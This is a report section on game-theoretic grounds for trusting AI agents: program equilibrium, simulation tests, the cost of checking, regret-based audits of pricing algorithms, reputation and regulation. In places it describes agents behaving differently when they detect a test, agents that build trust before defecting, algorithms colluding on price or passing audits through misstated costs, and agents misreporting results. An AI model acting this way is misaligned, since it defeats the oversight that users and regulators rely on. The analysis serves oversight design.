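People who learned to choose GPT-4o in the trust game described earlier did well. But they couldn't infer from its record what the next version would do, or what a copy would do if its owner had told it to keep more. To trust an agent with good reason, a person needs to know why it will keep behaving well, or at least that she would soon notice if it stopped. Game theorists have proposed several grounds for such trust, but they developed most of them for players of the same kind, and some fail when one player is a person.

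### Programs that read each other

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise to cooperate is worth little, because each player earns more by breaking it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, shows how computer programs can get round this. Each player submits a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both players submit this rule:

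*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 under the payoffs from the beginning of the report. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program finds a different text and defects. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Unlike grim trigger, it requires neither a second round nor patient players, because the punishment comes in the same round as the betrayal.

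The method relies on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players. Each program makes an agreed move if all the texts match and punishes any player whose text differs. Players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure if all the others worked against them. Some of these outcomes are bad for outsiders. For example, the two sellers from the beginning of the report could submit programs that charge 6 if the texts match and 2 if they don't, and their buyers would pay the monopoly price from the first day.

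Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) says that standard learning algorithms end up defecting in such program games.

Comparing texts is also fragile. If one player adds a single space, both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that responds to what the other program does. In the version Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, it cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the other program's move.

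When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another inside it, but every step has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain with cooperation. The chain ends after about 100 steps on average, and every program in it then copies that cooperation. If a player submits a program that always defects, the other program defects 99 per cent of the time, and the player averages about 1.04 instead of 3. Oesterheld compares this method to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

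### What a person can do instead

All these programs need a computer that shows each of them the other's actual source code and then runs exactly that code. A person has no code to submit, and nobody can run her in advance to see what she will do. She can't read the agent either, since even an expert who could see every number inside a language model usually couldn't use them to predict how it would play.

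Nobody can read the person's intentions, but this matters less if she moves first. Suppose an agent always copies what its human partner has just done. She gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she has a reason to cooperate, and the agent doesn't need to predict her. She does need somebody she trusts to confirm that the agent follows this rule. An agent that has to choose first or at the same time can't protect itself this way. If it were committed to always cooperating, she could get 5 by defecting, and many people in the experiments did exploit agents they expected to cooperate.

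*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a contract between people as a conditional commitment, because each side promises to honour it if the other does. A court then does the job of the shared computer. The paper also gives an example of how conditional commitments can hurt buyers. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop can win customers by undercutting, and all of them can charge the monopoly price.

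Conitzer and Oesterheld propose a research agenda that ranges from methods people already use, such as repetition, to others that would be far-fetched for people. One method is disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and verify each step before taking the next. States can do this with warheads, and programmers could do it by adding lines of code that rule out certain moves. A person could take part by, for example, paying a deposit in stages. An agent that faces a copy of itself may also cooperate because it reasons that the copy will make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, and it doesn't help a person, who isn't a copy of the agent.

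Simulation is more useful to the sender. In the trust game, suppose she can send the agent 10 coins, which become 30, and the agent can return 15 or nothing. With probability t, she first simulates the game and sends the coins only if the agent returns 15 in the simulation. Otherwise she sends them without simulating. If the agent can't tell the simulation from the real game, it has to follow the same policy in both. Returning 15 earns it 15. Returning nothing earns it 0 if she simulates and 30 if she doesn't, which averages 30(1 − t). Returning 15 is therefore at least as good for the agent when t is 1/2 or more.

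A person has an advantage over an AI agent because she can test a copy of it, which the agent can't do with her. But the test fails if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a laboratory test.

Agents could also make a promise credible by showing each other, or a person, part of their code or written reasoning. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the open question of how readable agents need to be to encourage cooperation or discourage collusion. These aims can conflict, since two sellers' programs could use the same openness to fix a price.

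### When checking is worth its cost

Most people who use an agent will judge it by what it has done, rather than by reading its code or simulating it. Checking what it has done takes effort. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) gives the example of a sales agent on a shopping site. The customer can't easily tell whether the agent recommended a product because it suits her or because the shop earns more on it.

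In one model, trust is a decision to check less. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have to pay to find out what their partner did. A tit-for-tat player pays in every round. A trusting cooperator starts by playing tit-for-tat, but once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, it keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat. A third type of player exploits this strategy by cooperating until its partner trusts it and then defecting.

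Their payoffs can show when a check is worthwhile. A cooperator gets 1 if her partner cooperates and −1 if it defects, and each check reduces her payoff by 0.25. Suppose she has begun to trust an agent, 47 rounds remain, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will now start to defect. Once she finds out, she can defect too and get 0, so each round of defection before then leaves her 1 worse off.

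If she checks in a share p of the rounds, an honest agent costs her 47 × 0.25 × p in checks. A dishonest one deceives her for about 1/p rounds. (This leaves out the one check that exposes it and assumes that she then stops paying for checks.) Her expected cost is roughly

0.9 × 11.75p + 0.1/p.

| How often she checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss from defections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 10.6 | 0.1 | 10.7 |
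| One round in four | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| One round in ten | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Never | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Checking about one round in ten is best. Even blind trust is cheaper here than constant checking, and it remains so until the chance of a dishonest agent reaches about 20 per cent. In general, if d is the chance that the agent is dishonest, L the loss per undetected round, n the number of rounds left and k the cost of a check, the best rate is

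p = √(dL / ((1 − d)nk)).

She should check twice as often if she would lose four times as much from a defection, and almost every round if she would lose 100 times as much.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tended to imitate those who earned more. Trusting cooperators were the most common type when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When the reduction was much larger, players who always defected took over. Allowing trust usually raised cooperation, but lowered it when the reduction was small and trusting players rarely checked. In short relationships with very high stakes, players who waited to be trusted before defecting did best.

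Han and colleagues' model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is doubtful when a person checks an AI agent. A customer can see whether a shop charged her the right amount, but she may examine a recommendation carefully and still miss the reason for it. If half of her checks miss a defection, a dishonest agent will deceive her for twice as long. A company can also change its agent overnight, and a customer who doesn't hear of the update won't know to start checking again. Han and colleagues tested their model only in simulation, so it shows when checking less often could be worthwhile, but not whether people check at close to the best rate.

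### When everyone leaves the checking to others

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the choice between verifying an AI system's answers and delegating to it as a prisoner's dilemma among users. A user might accept an answer only after reconstructing the reasons for it, accept it by default, or do something in between. All users benefit if the work they pass to one another is reliable, but each can save effort by not verifying her own share. People who keep verifying produce less than those who don't, so competition may push them to stop as well. Hila calls this result lock-in, and suggests that people who stop checking may also lose the ability to do it.

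A similar problem arises in the earlier example if ten people use the same agent and whoever catches it defecting warns the rest. The group would do best if someone checked in about 31 per cent of rounds. But a user who considers only her own interests has no reason to add a check once the group is checking about 10 per cent of rounds, the rate she would choose if she were the only user.

Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and presents no data. The dilemma may not arise when a user bears the whole loss herself, as when she checks a payment from her own bank account. When errors affect other people, Hila proposes changing the payoffs through institutional measures such as disclosure rules, audits and penalties.

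### Testing a seller's prices for regret

An auditor can check an AI agent on behalf of many people. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline and others proposed that regulators audit pricing algorithms using sellers' data, without needing access to their code. Hartline, Wang and Zhang improve the test used in the audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025).

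The test uses regret, the measure behind the price limits in the previous section. The auditor records the seller's price and sales in each round, along with the probabilities the algorithm gave to different prices. The auditor then uses these records to estimate what other prices would have earned.

Ordinary regret is a lenient test because it compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price. Suppose two sellers have no costs and charge whole-number prices. Each day, one buyer goes to the cheaper seller, or to either with equal chance if they charge the same.

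| | Rival charges | Seller charges | Seller earns on average | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd days | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9, by charging 9 |
| Even days | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5, by charging 5 |

The seller averages 5 a day. No fixed price would have earned her more, so her ordinary regret is zero, even though the two sellers share the market at the highest price on odd days. Hartline and colleagues use calibrated regret, which also counts what she could have gained by replacing one of her prices with another every time she charged it. Charging 9 whenever she charged 10 would have earned her 4 more on half of the days, so her calibrated regret is 2 a day.

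Hartline and colleagues prove that this difference matters even when neither seller has private information about buyers. They construct a market in which one seller uses a common type of no-regret algorithm and the other steers it into charging high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers profit, and both would pass a regulator's test that checked only for ordinary regret, because their ordinary regret still shrinks towards zero.

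The original test worked only for algorithms that had some chance of choosing each price in every round. Real sellers may have harmless reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The new test allows sellers to avoid prices, but makes the worst assumption about untried prices that is consistent with the data. A seller passes if her calibrated regret is low even under that assumption.

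If a seller passes the test, she responded to her rivals' actual prices about as profitably as she could have. Passing rules out the pattern in Werner's experiment, where two algorithms kept the price at 4 even though undercutting would have earned more in that round. But it doesn't rule out every way of keeping prices high.

The regulator may not know the seller's costs, for example. The two sellers from the beginning of the report, who share ten buyers at a price of 6, should both fail the audit, because either could nearly double her profit by charging 5.99. But if a seller could convince the regulator that each unit costs her 5.98 instead of 2, she would seem to earn 10 cents whether she kept the price at 6 or undercut by a cent, so her regret would disappear. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning algorithms that had reached high prices. They failed the audit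 when the regulator knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the regulator allowed for much higher costs. The regulator therefore has to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market.

The audit also covers only one run of the algorithm, so a seller who passes this year may charge collusive prices next year, after new rivals enter or the software learns something new. And a seller can pass while profiting from other sellers' collusion, for example by charging 9 when they all charge 10. The regulator would need to audit the others to discover the collusion.

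The method works less well for human sellers. A shopkeeper doesn't choose her prices with known probabilities, and she might fail just because she fears a price war.

Low regret can give buyers a reason to trust a seller, but it isn't a reason to trust an agent as a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with no regret almost always defects. An agent could therefore pass an audit for low regret by defecting, which would make it a bad partner.

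### Identity, records and reputation

If something goes wrong, people need to establish who was responsible. *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings) includes accountability in its definition of a trustworthy partnership, alongside the ability of people and machines to rely on each other. The paper describes a disaster in which drones take photographs, people and software label them, other people choose where to send food, and planning software helps route the deliveries. A mistake at any step could cause a food package to be lost. Records of each decision and the data behind it could help trace the cause, but they become hard to analyse in large systems that produce a lot of data every second.

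Records also make reputation possible. Someone who deals with an agent only once can't punish it afterwards, but later users can avoid it if they know what it did. Suppose that in each round a new sender decides whether to give the agent 10 coins, which become 30. If the agent always returns half, it earns 15 a round, worth 15/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the value to the agent of a coin next round relative to a coin now. If it keeps everything, it earns 30 once and nothing afterwards, because nobody trusts it again. Returning half earns at least as much if 15/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The threshold would be the same if one sender played every round.

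The calculation assumes that the record stays with the agent. If the owner can relaunch the agent under a new name for less than it gains by cheating, the threat of a bad record won't deter cheating. Users also have to know whether the model behind a name has changed. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the candidates were anonymous, so none had a reputation of its own to protect.

Cooperation that relies on reputation can also break down suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network and other players refuse to cooperate with the defector. As the researchers gradually changed the conditions, the largest group that could sustain cooperation abruptly shrank from all the players to none.

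Liability gives the owner a further reason to keep the agent honest. If the owner gains 15 coins when the agent keeps all 30, and victims can prove it in one case out of three, compensation has to be at least 45 coins to cancel the gain on average. Better records would help victims prove more cases, so compensation could be lower.

### Users, developers and regulators

Someone also has to enforce the rules, which takes effort. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) studies a game between a user, a developer and a regulator. If the user adopts the product, the developer and the regulator each get a payoff of 4. Making the product safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5. Enforcing the rules lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5, and punishing an offender lowers it by another 0.5 and the offender's by 1.5. The table shows the developer's payoff and then the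 regulator's when the user trusts unconditionally, leaving out any reward for catching offenders.

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 4 |
| **Developer breaks the rules** | 2.5 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

Enforcement gives the developer a good reason to comply, but the regulator always does better by being lenient. A reward of more than 1 for catching an offender would make enforcement the regulator's better choice, but only while there are offenders to catch.

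The user can change this by trusting only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A lenient regulator then gets a payoff of 0, because nobody adopts the product, while a strict one gets 3.5. Enforcement, compliance and trust now form an equilibrium. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the strict regulator gets −1 and would rather be lenient. Conditional trust also requires users to know how strict the regulator is, which is hard for somebody choosing a chatbot to find out.

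Buscemi and colleagues had language models play all three roles. In single-round games, conditional trust encouraged enforcement and safe development when every player was a copy of GPT-4o, but produced little trust when every player was a copy of Mistral Large. Both models are now old, and no people took part, so the experiment is better evidence of how much these models differ than of how real users would respond to regulation.

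Researchers still have to test many of the mechanisms such institutions would need. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million for work on the safety of large groups of agents with different owners. One of its four priorities is to stress-test the protocols for agents' identity, reputation and commitments. The others are realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, and ways to monitor agents already in use.

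### Can an agent that loses nothing cooperate?

One might object that people can rely on an AI agent, as they rely on a bridge, but can't bargain or cooperate with it. On this view, cooperation in a repeated game depends on the threat of a loss, and an agent doesn't lose money when customers leave or a court awards damages.

The usual reply is that the agent's owner can be the party with something to lose, since the owner loses the customers, pays the damages and decides whether to keep using the agent. Program equilibrium already works this way, because the players in Tennenholtz's game are the people who submit the programs. Some agents also respond to losses without suffering from them in any ordinary sense. A Q-learning algorithm lowers its estimate of a move's value when the move brings in less than estimated, so a threat can change its behaviour while it is still learning. Developers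 can also retrain a language model after it behaves badly. AISI points out that this changes the agent's goals, a possibility that economic models rarely consider.

This reply works only if people can identify the owner and the owner has enough to lose. If the owner in the liability example had only 20 coins, the expected penalty would be less than 7, well below the 15 gained by cheating. The owner must also control what the agent does. In the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who asked only for profit left the machine to work out which numbers to misreport. Liability could make such owners write more careful instructions, but it can't prevent every mistake an agent makes by misunderstanding them.

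Careful owners may still get a bad result when their agents meet. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that each provide part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent earns the service's quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. When both choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. The other then does better by dropping to 5, and this continues until both choose 0 and earn 2, which is the only equilibrium. Each agent's payoff is always within 4 points of the quality the users get, yet the users end up with the worst possible service.
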